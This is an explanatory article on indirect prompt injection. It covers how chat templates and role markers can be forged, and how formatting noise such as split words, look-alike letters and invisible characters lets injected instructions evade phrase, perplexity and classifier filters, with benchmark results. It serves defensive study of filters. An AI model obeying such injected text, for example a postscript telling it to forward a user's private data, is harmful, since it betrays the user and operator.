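# Formatting Noise and Forged Chat Boundaries in Injected Text: How They Get Past Heuristic Filters and Why Models Obey Them

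## How a chat model receives messages and where injected text enters

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model reads as data, so that the model acts on them. The material may be an email, a web page, a product review, a student's essay or a scientific manuscript. Someone asks a model to summarise or judge it, but its writer has a stake in the answer and has added a sentence meant for the model. The document is the content under review, and the injected text is the part its author wrote to steer the model. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) attributes the weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

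Operators of such systems often put a heuristic filter in front of the model, which flags text by surface features such as suspicious phrases, character counts or improbable wording. Attackers have two devices that help against simple filters. Formatting noise consists of stray delimiters, odd spacing or substituted characters that change the form of a text but not its message. A forged boundary is a string of characters inside the content that imitates the marker between two messages, suggesting that someone else has started to speak. It is hard to see from a chat window why either device should work, because the window shows something quite different from what the model receives.

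### One stream of tokens

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a chat model's input as a single continuous string, although the screen shows separate messages, each with a clear sender. The string contains the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user's messages, the output of any tools, and the model's own earlier replies. Software splits this text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again.

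A sequence like this has no built-in divisions, so the software has to supply them. Every message has a role that identifies who produced it (system, user, assistant or tool). A chat template is the fixed format that turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. Role markers are the tokens or characters in the template that show where a message begins or ends and whose it is. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), written for the security company HiddenLayer, works through the conversion on a short conversation. The software first tokenises the contents of each message as ordinary text, then joins the messages into one block and puts the markers between them.

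The order of those steps matters because of reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that the designers set aside for the chat template and that ordinary text should never produce. If the ordinary vocabulary has 128,000 entries, the reserved ones might have numbers from 128,001 upwards. The software tokenises the contents before it adds the reserved tokens, so a person who types the characters of a marker gets only punctuation and letters. Yeung shows that the same characters, from the opening of a system message, make 3 tokens when the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o recognises reserved tokens and 13 when it does not.

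In principle, a model can always tell who wrote a piece of text by looking back to the most recent reserved token and reading the role name that follows it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) states this rule and adds that a network of only two layers could carry it out. But nothing in the architecture makes a model use the rule. It learns what the markers mean from examples. In *Inside the Prompt*, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without conversational training receives the greeting "Hello!" and continues the text instead of replying. Developers make such a model conversational by training it further on many dialogues in the template's format, and what it learns from them may be looser than the rule its designers intended.

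### From typed labels to chat markup

Roles began as labels that people typed into their prompts. Around 2020, GPT-3 might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because one sum can plausibly follow another. According to Ye and colleagues, people got around this by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The training text included plenty of written dialogue, so these labels made an answer the likely continuation. Anyone could type the labels, including the author of a document that somebody else pasted into the prompt.

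With ChatGPT, in 2022, OpenAI had software insert the labels instead of users. It opened the underlying models to developers in March 2023. OpenAI explained in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that earlier GPT models took unstructured text, whereas the new ones took a sequence of messages. It added that the models still received this input as a sequence of tokens, in a new format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML).

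OpenAI has withdrawn its documentation of ChatML, but a GitHub user, edwardzjl (2023), kept a copy titled *openai's chat markup language*. It describes two ways for developers to write down a conversation. The first is a list in which each marker is a separate item from the text. The second puts everything into one plain string, and OpenAI called it "unsafe" because a user who typed the marker syntax could inject a message. The company compared the problem to SQL injection, an attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Still, OpenAI wrote that markers would make the source of each piece of text explicit to the model, which offered "an opportunity to mitigate and eventually solve injections".

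In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison's (2024) *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, complained that tokenisers were still turning marker syntax in input text into real reserved tokens, and he made the same comparison with SQL. Tokenising the contents separately, as in Yeung's example, fixes this fault. It doesn't change how a model responds to the 13 ordinary tokens that spell a marker, so an attacker who can only contribute text can still use them to forge a boundary.

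### Which role outranks which

Since 2023 roles have come to carry authority as well as identity. The fullest public statement of the ranking is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in which the company sets out how its models should behave. Its levels run as follows, from the highest down:

- Root: fixed rules in the *Model Spec* itself, which no message can override.
- System: rules from OpenAI, some of which arrive in system messages.
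- Developer: instructions from the firm that built the application.
- User: instructions from the person using it.
- Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.
- No authority: assistant and tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside any other message.

When two instructions conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence, and at the same level a later message replaces an earlier one. Edelman and colleagues call this general scheme the instruction hierarchy and say that developers train modern agents (models that act through tools, for example by sending email) to follow it. A user's instruction should take precedence over one in a tool's output.

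OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, though the new version names manipulation by third parties among the main sources of risk. The ranking in the chain of command is still a goal of training. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not fully reflect the document, and it said the same of the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

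In the 2025 version, the user role covers input from end users, but OpenAI also describes it as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". This causes trouble for anyone who gives a model a document to assess, because text that nobody intends as a command often arrives under the same label as user commands the model is meant to follow.

### A manuscript on its way to the model

Suppose a referee wants a chat model's first opinion on a three-page manuscript about moss on slate roofs. Near the end of the introduction, the author has innocently written, "Readers should begin with the table of sites before judging the results."

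The manuscript starts as a PDF file, which stores characters together with their positions, fonts and colours. A program extracts the text. Typically it keeps the characters and drops their appearance, so white letters on a white page come out like any others, and some authors of real manuscripts have hidden prompts in this way. The referee's software pastes the extracted text below the request, and the chat template wraps the result in markers. The model then receives these parts in this order:

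| Part of the stream | Who wrote it | Role it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions to be accurate and brief | The firm running the service | System |
| "Assess the methods and evidence in the manuscript below." | The referee | User |
| The manuscript, with the author's sentence in its introduction | The author | User |
| The marker that opens the reply | The chat template | Assistant |

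No role marker separates the referee's request from the manuscript, perhaps only a line break. The author's sentence comes a few hundred tokens after the request, under the same role label, and also tells the reader what to do. This instruction is harmless, because looking at the table of sites first does not hurt the model's answer. But the token stream would have had exactly the same structure if the author had asked for a high mark instead.

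Taken literally, the *Model Spec* treats any unquoted plain text in a system, developer or user message as a possible instruction. The referee put no quotation marks round the manuscript, so its text could count as instructions. If the referee had sent the request first and pasted the manuscript into a second message, the rule that later messages replace earlier ones would have favoured the author. OpenAI obviously does not want this result. It tells the model to consider what the user intends, and to ask before taking an action with serious consequences when the origin of an instruction is unclear. In an example very close to the manuscript case, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with a postscript asking the assistant to search the user's email for private numbers and forward them to a stranger. OpenAI says the model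 should draft the summary and ask whether the user really meant the last part. That seems sensible, but it depends on a judgement about meaning by the same model that the postscript was written to steer.

If the model fetches the manuscript itself through a tool, the text arrives under the tool role and has no authority. This is better in principle, but the role label may come thousands of tokens before the sentence it applies to. In the web-browsing case that Ye and colleagues describe, the injected command is a few tokens in a huge block of tool output, and it succeeds if the model treats it as something the user said.

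### What the filter reads and what the model reads

A heuristic filter in this chain would normally run on the extracted text, before the template adds anything. It can search that string of characters for phrases or count unusual symbols, but it has no role information and may not receive the referee's request. The model processes tokens in order, each in the context of all those before it, so the effect of a sentence depends on the text that precedes it.

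The filter and the model can therefore judge the same text differently. A filter that looks for commands addressed to readers would flag the remark about the table of sites, which asks for nothing improper. A manuscript about prompt injection might set off a phrase list on every page because it quotes attacks as examples. Attackers want the opposite error, where the filter misses an attack. A few stray characters inside a phrase can prevent an exact match while the model still understands the phrase. A filter with no pattern for a particular role marker will also ignore a string that spells it, though the model may read the string as a change of speaker.

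### Measuring attacks and filters

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected text asks. Many of the published figures come from two test suites. One is *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each user request needs a tool that returns outside text, such as a product review or an email. A case starts when the tool returns its tampered result, and the attack succeeds if the agent then calls the harmful tool or, where the aim is theft, both collects the user's data and sends it away.

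AgentDojo, the suite by Debenedetti and colleagues, has agents carry out 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking applications that change as the agent acts. It had 629 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's goal at its release, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900. After each run, ordinary code inspects the application to check, for example, whether an email was sent, because a language model acting as judge might itself fall for the injected text.

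The attack success rate depends a good deal on which outputs are counted and what qualifies as a success. Zhan and colleagues reported in 2024 that an agent built on GPT-4 followed injected instructions 24% of the time, but they left out malformed outputs, which don't show whether the agent resisted or obeyed. Debenedetti and colleagues count every pairing, and sometimes score a pairing as a success if any one of several attacks works. The latter method comes closer to measuring the success of an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the injected text to suit.

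Edelman and colleagues added a control that turns out to matter. In their version of AgentDojo's office tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the malicious tasks when they arrived in a tool's output dressed up as a user's message. Taken alone, that might pass for fair resistance. But when the real user asked for the same tasks openly, the model carried out 28.6%. It was refusing the tasks, and the forgery cost the attacker nothing. (The experimenters let the attacker insert any characters at all, which is more generous than the suite's usual rules, so the figure does not compare directly with others from AgentDojo.)

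For an attack that has to pass a filter first, the success rate is a product:

attack success rate = share of injected texts that pass the filter × share of those that the model obeys

If 40 of 100 injected texts get past the filter and the model obeys half of those, the attack success rate is 20%. Adding formatting noise may get more texts past the filter but lower the share the model obeys, since text garbled enough to escape every pattern may also be too garbled to follow.

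A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, and attack success rates don't measure it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and in 8% once they added defences such as a separate detector. A filter that blocked every document would bring the attack success rate to zero, but it would also block every honest author's work. When attacks are rare, even a modest false positive rate can mean that most flagged texts are harmless. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 submissions, 10 of which contain injected text, and its filter catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The filter flags about 50 harmless manuscripts along with the 9 that contain injected text, so about five in six of the flagged manuscripts come from authors who did nothing wrong.

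## What heuristic filters measure

Which harmless manuscripts a filter flags depends on what it computes. A designer can have the filter compare a text with a collection of known attacks to see whether it resembles them, or with a collection of harmless documents of the same kind to see whether it differs from them.

The answers can contradict each other. An attack quoted in a manuscript about prompt injection matches a known attack exactly, but it is ordinary in a paper on that subject. Conversely, a résumé might list forty software skills at the foot of the page in white letters on white. The list contains no request, so it matches no known attack, but honest applicants have no reason to hide their skills.

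Résumés like this one turn out to be the usual case. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. More than 90% of the injected passages contained no explicit instruction. (Zhang and colleagues count hidden keywords as prompt injection. A stricter definition would leave most of these passages out.)

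### Phrases and patterns

The simplest filter searches the extracted text for listed phrases or patterns and returns the matching passages. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes an open-source résumé filter. Its patterns cover text that addresses the evaluator instead of describing the candidate, including orders to disregard earlier instructions, demands for a particular score, requests for secrecy and imitation role markers.

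Every finding has a severity weight. ResumeShield starts with the highest weight and adds a reduced amount for each further finding of weight w:

new risk = old risk + w × (1 − old risk) / 2

Two findings, each with a weight of 0.5, would give a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.625. The filter labels a résumé suspicious from 0.30 and malicious from 0.70, so this one would be suspicious. The halving keeps a few weak signals from getting a résumé labeled malicious. Barach set the weights by hand and recommends that operators tune them.

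Phrase lists catch more hidden prompts because attackers often copy one another. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) reports a July 2025 search for known phrases that found 18 preprints with hidden prompts, seven of which used exactly the same words. Lin treats the 18 as a lower bound because authors could have removed their prompts before posting. A phrase search also misses any wording that isn't on the list.

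Barach tested the filter on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained injected text. Half of the injections used well-known wording, and half were paraphrases Barach wrote to avoid the filter's patterns. Most were hidden, and other checks could catch those, but eight were in plain view, where only the patterns could catch them. Of those eight, the filter caught all four in well-known wording and none of the four paraphrases.

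A looser kind of matching compares meanings. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool for documents that slides a window over the text and converts each stretch into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The tool then compares each embedding with those of ten stock phrases. Rewording is less likely to defeat this method than to defeat an exact search, but an innocent sentence with a similar meaning can also match.

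### Visible text and extracted text

PhantomLint runs a second test on whatever its phrase check flags. It renders the smallest area of the page that contains the suspicious block as an image, then applies optical character recognition (OCR), which reads letters from pictures. Words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR result count as hidden. The tool reports only words that are both suspicious and hidden, so it would clear Murray's own paper, which prints several attack phrases in plain view.

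Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three of them, all wrongly, for a false positive rate of 0.092%. In two, the OCR had misread characters from outside the English alphabet, and in the third, the authors had deliberately set a long passage in tiny type. The organisers had earlier reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed them by then, or the tool may have missed them.

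PhantomLint also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents known to contain one, and did not flag six documents with visible prompts. But Murray had located most of these documents by searching the web for well-known attack phrases, so the test provides little evidence of how well PhantomLint finds hidden prompts with unfamiliar wording. The check is also slow, taking about 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop.

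Requiring both signals greatly lowers the false positive rate. If a phrase check wrongly flags 5% of harmless papers, a hidden-text check wrongly flags 2%, and their errors are independent, a filter that requires both signals will wrongly flag 0.1%, while one that accepts either will wrongly flag 6.9%. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose a rule of the more aggressive type, which rejects a manuscript solely because the parser and OCR outputs differ enough. They tested it on only 20 conference papers.

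Such a rule can easily raise false alarms on harmless academic PDFs. *LaTeX*, a typesetting system many scientists use, often embeds fonts without a table that links each printed shape to a character. The page looks right, but the extraction program has to guess at the text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes a scanner that raised many font warnings on academic papers for this reason. Of the high-confidence warnings, 30 were inspected at random, and all 30 were harmless. Columns and tables also triggered warnings about reading order, but the scanner rarely reported actual hidden text in harmless files.

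Zhang and colleagues skip OCR in the first stage of one of their detectors and measure the page directly. Their rules flag text in any of these cases:

- The font is smaller than 4 points.
- The text colour lies within a distance of 15 from the background colour, where red, green and blue each run from 0 to 255.
- The brightness of the pixels in the text's area has a standard deviation below 3.
- Ink covers less than 1.5% of that area.

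Nearly white letters (254, 254, 254) on a white page are at a distance of 1.7 from the background colour, so the colour rule flags them. Letters at (245, 245, 245) are at a distance of 17.3, so the rule misses them, though the brightness rule may still catch them. A language model then decides whether each flagged excerpt is manipulation or an accident of layout. This reduces false alarms but again exposes a language model to the attacker's words.

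A filter needs both the page image and the extracted text to make any such comparison. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that a detector limited to embedded text may miss an attack that appears only in the rendered pixels, while an OCR-only detector may miss content hidden in the file. An injected sentence in ordinary black type passes every comparison, and a plain-text product review can't be checked this way because it has no page image.

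### Unusual characters

Character checks examine the extracted text without regard to its meaning. The filter looks up each character in Unicode, the standard that numbers and categorizes characters, and lists or counts the unusual ones. ResumeShield looks for invisible formatting characters, such as zero-width spaces and marks that reverse the direction of text. It also looks for words that mix Latin letters with another alphabet, because a writer may have swapped a letter for a lookalike, which can also prevent a phrase match. Other filters might measure the share of characters that are symbols.

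In Barach's tests, ResumeShield caught all 64 résumés with concealed text, including those with invisible characters and substituted letters, regardless of how the text was worded. Barach concludes that an attacker must either hide the text, which triggers one set of checks, or leave it visible to a human reader. This seems right for résumés, provided a person opens the file.

Heuristic filters typically err by flagging honest writing. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters apart, and many emoji are several symbols joined by another invisible character. A biologist who writes "μm" with the Greek letter mu mixes two alphabets in one word. ResumeShield flagged none of its clean résumés, but it had only 32, all synthetic. A filter that wrongly flags 9% of clean résumés would flag none of 32 about one time in twenty.

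### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The filter runs the text through a scoring model, which assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a negative log probability of about 3.0. A text that averages 3.0 has a perplexity of about 20, meaning it is as hard to predict as a fair draw among 20 tokens at every step. The filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

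In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter against 20-token gibberish strings that an optimiser had produced to override a model's refusals. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a reference set of ordinary-language requests, and the filter caught practically every attack. They also tried a windowed version, which scores short stretches of the text separately and flags the whole text if any stretch is too improbable. On average, the whole-text filter wrongly flagged 6% of normal instructions and the windowed one 9%.

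Windows are nevertheless necessary for long documents. Take a hypothetical manuscript of 10,000 tokens that average 3.0 each, and add 40 injected tokens. If the injected tokens are improbable, at 8.0 each, the new average is (10,000 × 3.0 + 40 × 8.0) / 10,040, or about 3.02:

| Text that the filter scores | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript alone | 3.0 | about 20.1 |
| Manuscript with 40 improbable tokens | 3.02 | about 20.5 |
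| 40-token window over the improbable tokens | 8.0 | about 2,980 |
| Manuscript with 40 fluent tokens | 3.0 | about 20.1 |
| 40-token window over the fluent tokens | 3.0 | about 20.1 |

A threshold between 20.1 and 20.5 would not work, because harmless manuscripts differ from one another by far more than that. The window makes the improbable injection obvious, but how obvious depends on the window's size and position. A 400-token window around the same injection averages 3.5 per token and scores only about 33, while a 40-token window that covers just half of it scores about 245. Neither version of the filter can detect fluent injected text at 3.0 per token, wherever the windows fall.

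Checking more windows also raises the chance of a false alarm. The manuscript contains 250 windows of 40 tokens. If one ordinary window in a thousand exceeds the threshold, and the windows are independent, the filter will flag 22% of harmless manuscripts of this length.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same split between gibberish and fluent text on real models. The researchers attacked an email assistant, with the perplexity threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails. The filter detected 75% of the gibberish attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected none of the attacks from two other methods, which produced readable sentences.

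An attacker may be able to close even a clear gap in average perplexity between malicious and clean text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), malicious documents had an average perplexity of 154.1 under GPT-2, a small language model, compared with 46.6 for clean documents from FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers. Repeating the malicious content closed the gap, because a language model can easily predict the second copy of a passage.

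*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports perplexity figures for attack passages that were fluent from the start and planted to corrupt a retrieval system's answers. On general-knowledge questions, the clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, and the planted ones clustered around 12.2. The area under the curve (AUC), here the chance that a random planted passage scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.548, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. On the financial texts, the planted passages were more fluent than the clean ones, so a filter for high perplexity missed them all.

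### Small trained classifiers

Instead of writing rules, developers can train a small language model on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. This classifier gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and the filter flags anything above a threshold, usually 0.5. The classifier learns whatever surface properties separate the two groups in its training examples, such as commands, capital letters or talk of instructions, and these may have little to do with attacks elsewhere. Some other detectors read the internal state of the model under attack.

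*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) compared fifteen such classifiers, with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They read 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, so a long manuscript does not fit. Some cut off the end, and others split the text and keep the highest score from any part.

Detectors work less well on long text. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) put Meta's classifier PromptGuard in front of a model and used an attack that combines several standard tricks. PromptGuard reduced the attack success rate from 97% to zero on questions about short encyclopaedia passages, but only from 89% to 83% on long government reports. Zhang and colleagues found general-purpose detectors similarly weak on résumés, which they attribute to the long legitimate text surrounding a short injection.

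To measure false positives, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo with no attacker present, which produced 339 outputs known to be harmless. Liu did the same for τ-bench, a simulated customer-service suite, and got 1,533 more. Liu then added the injected versions, along with emails, tables and code from a third benchmark, BIPIA. The table gives false positive rates at the default threshold. To measure detection, Liu reset each threshold so that the classifier flagged only 1% of the harmless texts in that benchmark.

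| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
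| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message that only confirmed a password change. If an agent stops whenever its filter flags something, PIGuard would block 60% of the AgentDojo tasks even with no attack present. Yet it is easily the best of the fifteen filters on BIPIA. Liu found the likely reason in PIGuard's published training data, which contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though none of the attack strings in the test.

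Training on similar-looking documents seems to be what helps a classifier detect injections. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs, the strongest classifier on both agent suites, had trained on injections inside documents and tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks. Liu's tests use only fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker would do better against every classifier in the table.

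Other results from 2026 fit this explanation. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that the classifier PromptSentinel-X had a false positive rate of 0.5% on a test set of 465 records, and attributes this to training and testing on the same kind of data. The paper presents a rival tool, but its objection is sound. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) evaluated classifiers on a much broader mixture of sources. ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% of harmless texts and caught 8% of indirect injections. A classifier from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

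### Why different documents need different thresholds

A score that is suspicious in one kind of document can be normal in another. Suppose a product review has 60 ordinary tokens at 3.0 each and the same 40 improbable tokens as before. The improbable tokens now make up 40% of the text, so the average rises to 5.0 and the perplexity to 148. A harmless table of part numbers might also average 5.0 per token. A perplexity threshold of 100 would catch the review without a window but would also flag the table, and a threshold of 200 would let both through.

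Each kind of content has its own sources of error:

- Manuscripts contain equations, foreign names and reference lists, which are hard to predict and can trip a windowed filter. Their fonts and columns also disturb hidden-text checks.
- Code is full of symbols, and its comments often consist of commands. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may all have naturally high perplexity.
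- Tables and tool outputs repeat field names and punctuation that few classifiers have seen in harmless training texts.
- Product reviews are short, so a few odd words change the average a lot. They also contain emoji and advice to the reader, such as "don't buy the blue one".

Liu's experiments show that formatting alone can cause many of the errors. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README files, the introductory pages of software projects, but only 5.6% after Liu removed their markup. Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed the share of attacks it caught at the default threshold. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so an operator who tested it only on those pages would not have expected the 66.9% it flagged on τ-bench.

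Which content is easy or difficult also varies from filter to filter. Geng and colleagues measured how well a model did its job on clean text with each detector in place. With DataSentinel, a fine-tuned language model that acts as a detector, the score fell from 0.28 to 0.04 for questions about research papers and from 0.61 to 0.33 for completing code. PromptGuard did not lower the score on the research papers, but it cut the score for answers drawn from web search results from 0.97 to 0.51.

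An operator can set a threshold by scoring a sample of harmless documents of the kind the filter will screen and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceed. The sample has to be large, since with 100 manuscripts that value depends on one unusual manuscript. It also has to be separate from the documents used to test the filter. Liu picked each 1% threshold on the same harmless texts used in the evaluation, and acknowledges that this overstates the classifiers' performance, because a real operator must choose the threshold before the documents arrive.

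## How formatting noise changes what a filter and a model read

In Liu's tests, markup and field names pushed harmless texts over a classifier's threshold. An attacker can exploit the same sensitivity by adding formatting noise to lower an injected text's score.

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) sort injections into six classes by how the writer constructed them, and one class covers how legible the text is to inspection. Formatting noise belongs in that class, but white letters on a white page do not, because the characters stay the same. They also found that attacks usually combine several techniques, so a real injection may well contain both noise and a forged boundary.

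### Five kinds of noise

Suppose a filter has the harmless phrase "table of sites", from the moss manuscript, on its list of suspicious phrases.

A writer might put the phrase between two rows of forty equals signs. An exact search still finds the phrase, but would miss it if slashes separated the words. Tokenisers often have single entries for common runs of symbols, so each row may become only a few tokens. A scoring model can easily predict the rest of a run, which lowers the average surprisal. If a 40-token window contains 20 improbable tokens at 8.0 nats each and 20 separator tokens at 0.5, its perplexity is about 70, compared with 2,980 for a window full of the improbable tokens. But the rows also raise the share of symbols in the text. The model may also read a separator line as the end of the document, in which case the line acts as a forged boundary.

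Adding one space to a word, as in "ta ble", defeats an exact search for it. The tokeniser then produces pieces such as "ta" and "ble" instead of "table". A designer can't sensibly list every split in advance, because even the words of "table of sites" have nine gaps between letters, and each gap may or may not hold a space, which makes 2⁹ = 512 versions. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), an early paper on evading hate-speech filters, pointed out how quickly the number of versions grows. It argued that extra spaces would hurt filters that work on whole words much more than filters that read single characters, which lose only the information in the space.

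Unusual spacing between words has a milder effect. If "table" is followed by two spaces, a search for the phrase with one space misses it, but a pattern that accepts any amount of space still finds it, and the tokens barely change. Putting a space after every letter has a larger effect because it turns most of the phrase into single-letter tokens.

Look-alike letters are different characters with the same shape. The Latin "a" has the Unicode number U+0061 and the Cyrillic one U+0430. A reader can't tell "table" with a Cyrillic "a" from the ordinary word, but a search for the Latin spelling misses it, and the tokeniser probably has no entry for the mixture. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains that in older classifiers such a word becomes an "unknown" token or a string of wrong pieces. Many newer tokenisers fall back on the bytes that encode the character, which loses no information, but the classifier's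 training data may not include attacks containing those pieces. Accented letters, full-width letters and digits in place of letters work in much the same way, except that people can see them.

Invisible characters, such as a zero-width space in the middle of "table", split the word for the search and the tokeniser, but a person still sees the whole word.

| Noise | Exact phrase search | Character check | Perplexity | Possible repair |
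|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator lines around the phrase | Still matches | More symbols | Tends to fall | Shorten repeated symbols |
| Split words | Fails | Often finds nothing | Rises near the split | Rejoin the pieces, with some errors |
| Extra spaces between words | Fails unless the pattern allows them | Little change | Little change | Replace each run with one space |
| Look-alike letters | Fails | Finds mixed alphabets | Depends on the scoring model | Use a table of look-alikes |
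| Invisible characters | Fails | Finds them | Can rise or fall | Delete them |

### Why the meaning often survives

An exact search compares characters one by one and fails at the first difference. A model uses all the tokens together, and its training text probably contained many typing errors, spaced-out headings and badly scanned pages. In "Readers should begin with the ta ble of sites", the rest of the sentence shows that "ta ble" is almost certainly "table".

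Unusual token boundaries alone seem to do little harm to a model's performance. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the open model Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance when researchers divided its input into tokens at random without changing the characters. Changing the characters can do more to weaken an attack. Forged chat templates succeeded against Qwen3 in 54.8% of attempts in their original form and 17.5% when written in look-alike characters.

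A model can recover garbled ordinary words because they have plenty of redundancy, but numbers, names and addresses have almost none. If noise changes the 4 in "see Table 4", nothing nearby shows which table the author meant. This matters to an attacker who needs the model to copy an exact email address, and much less to one who only wants a high mark. Each garbled word also makes its neighbours harder to recover, because it removes context that would have helped. A model has to decode encoded or upside-down text before it can understand it, and not every model can do that.

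### Escaping one check and tripping another

One invisible character inside a listed phrase stops an exact search from finding it. A filter that flags every invisible character would catch the change, but it would also flag many manuscripts that quote Persian, which uses such characters in normal spelling. If the operator allows ten per document to spare honest authors, an attacker who alters one word stays under the limit, while one who puts an invisible character after every letter exceeds it within a sentence. Noise makes a text look less like known attacks but also less like ordinary writing, and a small amount may be enough to hide an attack without making the text look very unusual.

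Splitting words affects perplexity similarly. Suppose someone spaces out the five letters of "table" in a 40-token window. If each letter becomes a token with a loss of 8.0 nats and the other 35 tokens stay at 3.0, the window's perplexity rises from about 20 to 38. An equation or a list of references could raise it by a similar amount. Spacing out every word would push perplexity much higher and make the text stand out.

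But noise doesn't always make text less predictable. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text, not injection filters, but some of these detectors compute the same average log probability as a perplexity filter, and others are small trained classifiers. Shill and Nandi set each threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human writing, then inserted zero-width characters so densely that almost no three-character sequence of the original survived. Two trained classifiers that had caught 23% and 24% of machine-written texts now caught none, while the log-probability detector flagged 98% of the human texts.

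That detector classifies predictable text as machine-written, so the invisible characters must have made the text more predictable on average. This is probably because the characters repeat, and a scoring model soon assigns a high probability to a repeated character. An injection filter that flags high perplexity would therefore have been more likely to pass these texts, though a simple count of invisible characters would have caught them.

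Look-alike letters had no consistent effect. One detection method flagged 70% of the altered human texts when it used GPT-2 as its scoring model, but 1% when it used the larger GPT-Neo. Operators therefore have to test each kind of noise on the scoring model they use.

### Altered characters against injection classifiers

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, ran 476 prompt injections through five detectors, including Microsoft's commercial Azure Prompt Shield. They altered the characters in twelve ways, such as using look-alikes, accents, invisible characters or spaces between letters. Separately, they used eight automated methods that swap words or introduce spelling errors. The table shows the share of malicious texts that each detector labelled harmless, averaged within each group of methods.

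| Detector | Missed before alteration | Missed after character changes | Missed after word and spelling changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 0.9% | 88.0% | 14.8% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 61.7% | 77.3% | 95.2% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.1% | 72.0% | 62.9% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70.4% | 2.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15.9% | 20.3% | 67.9% |

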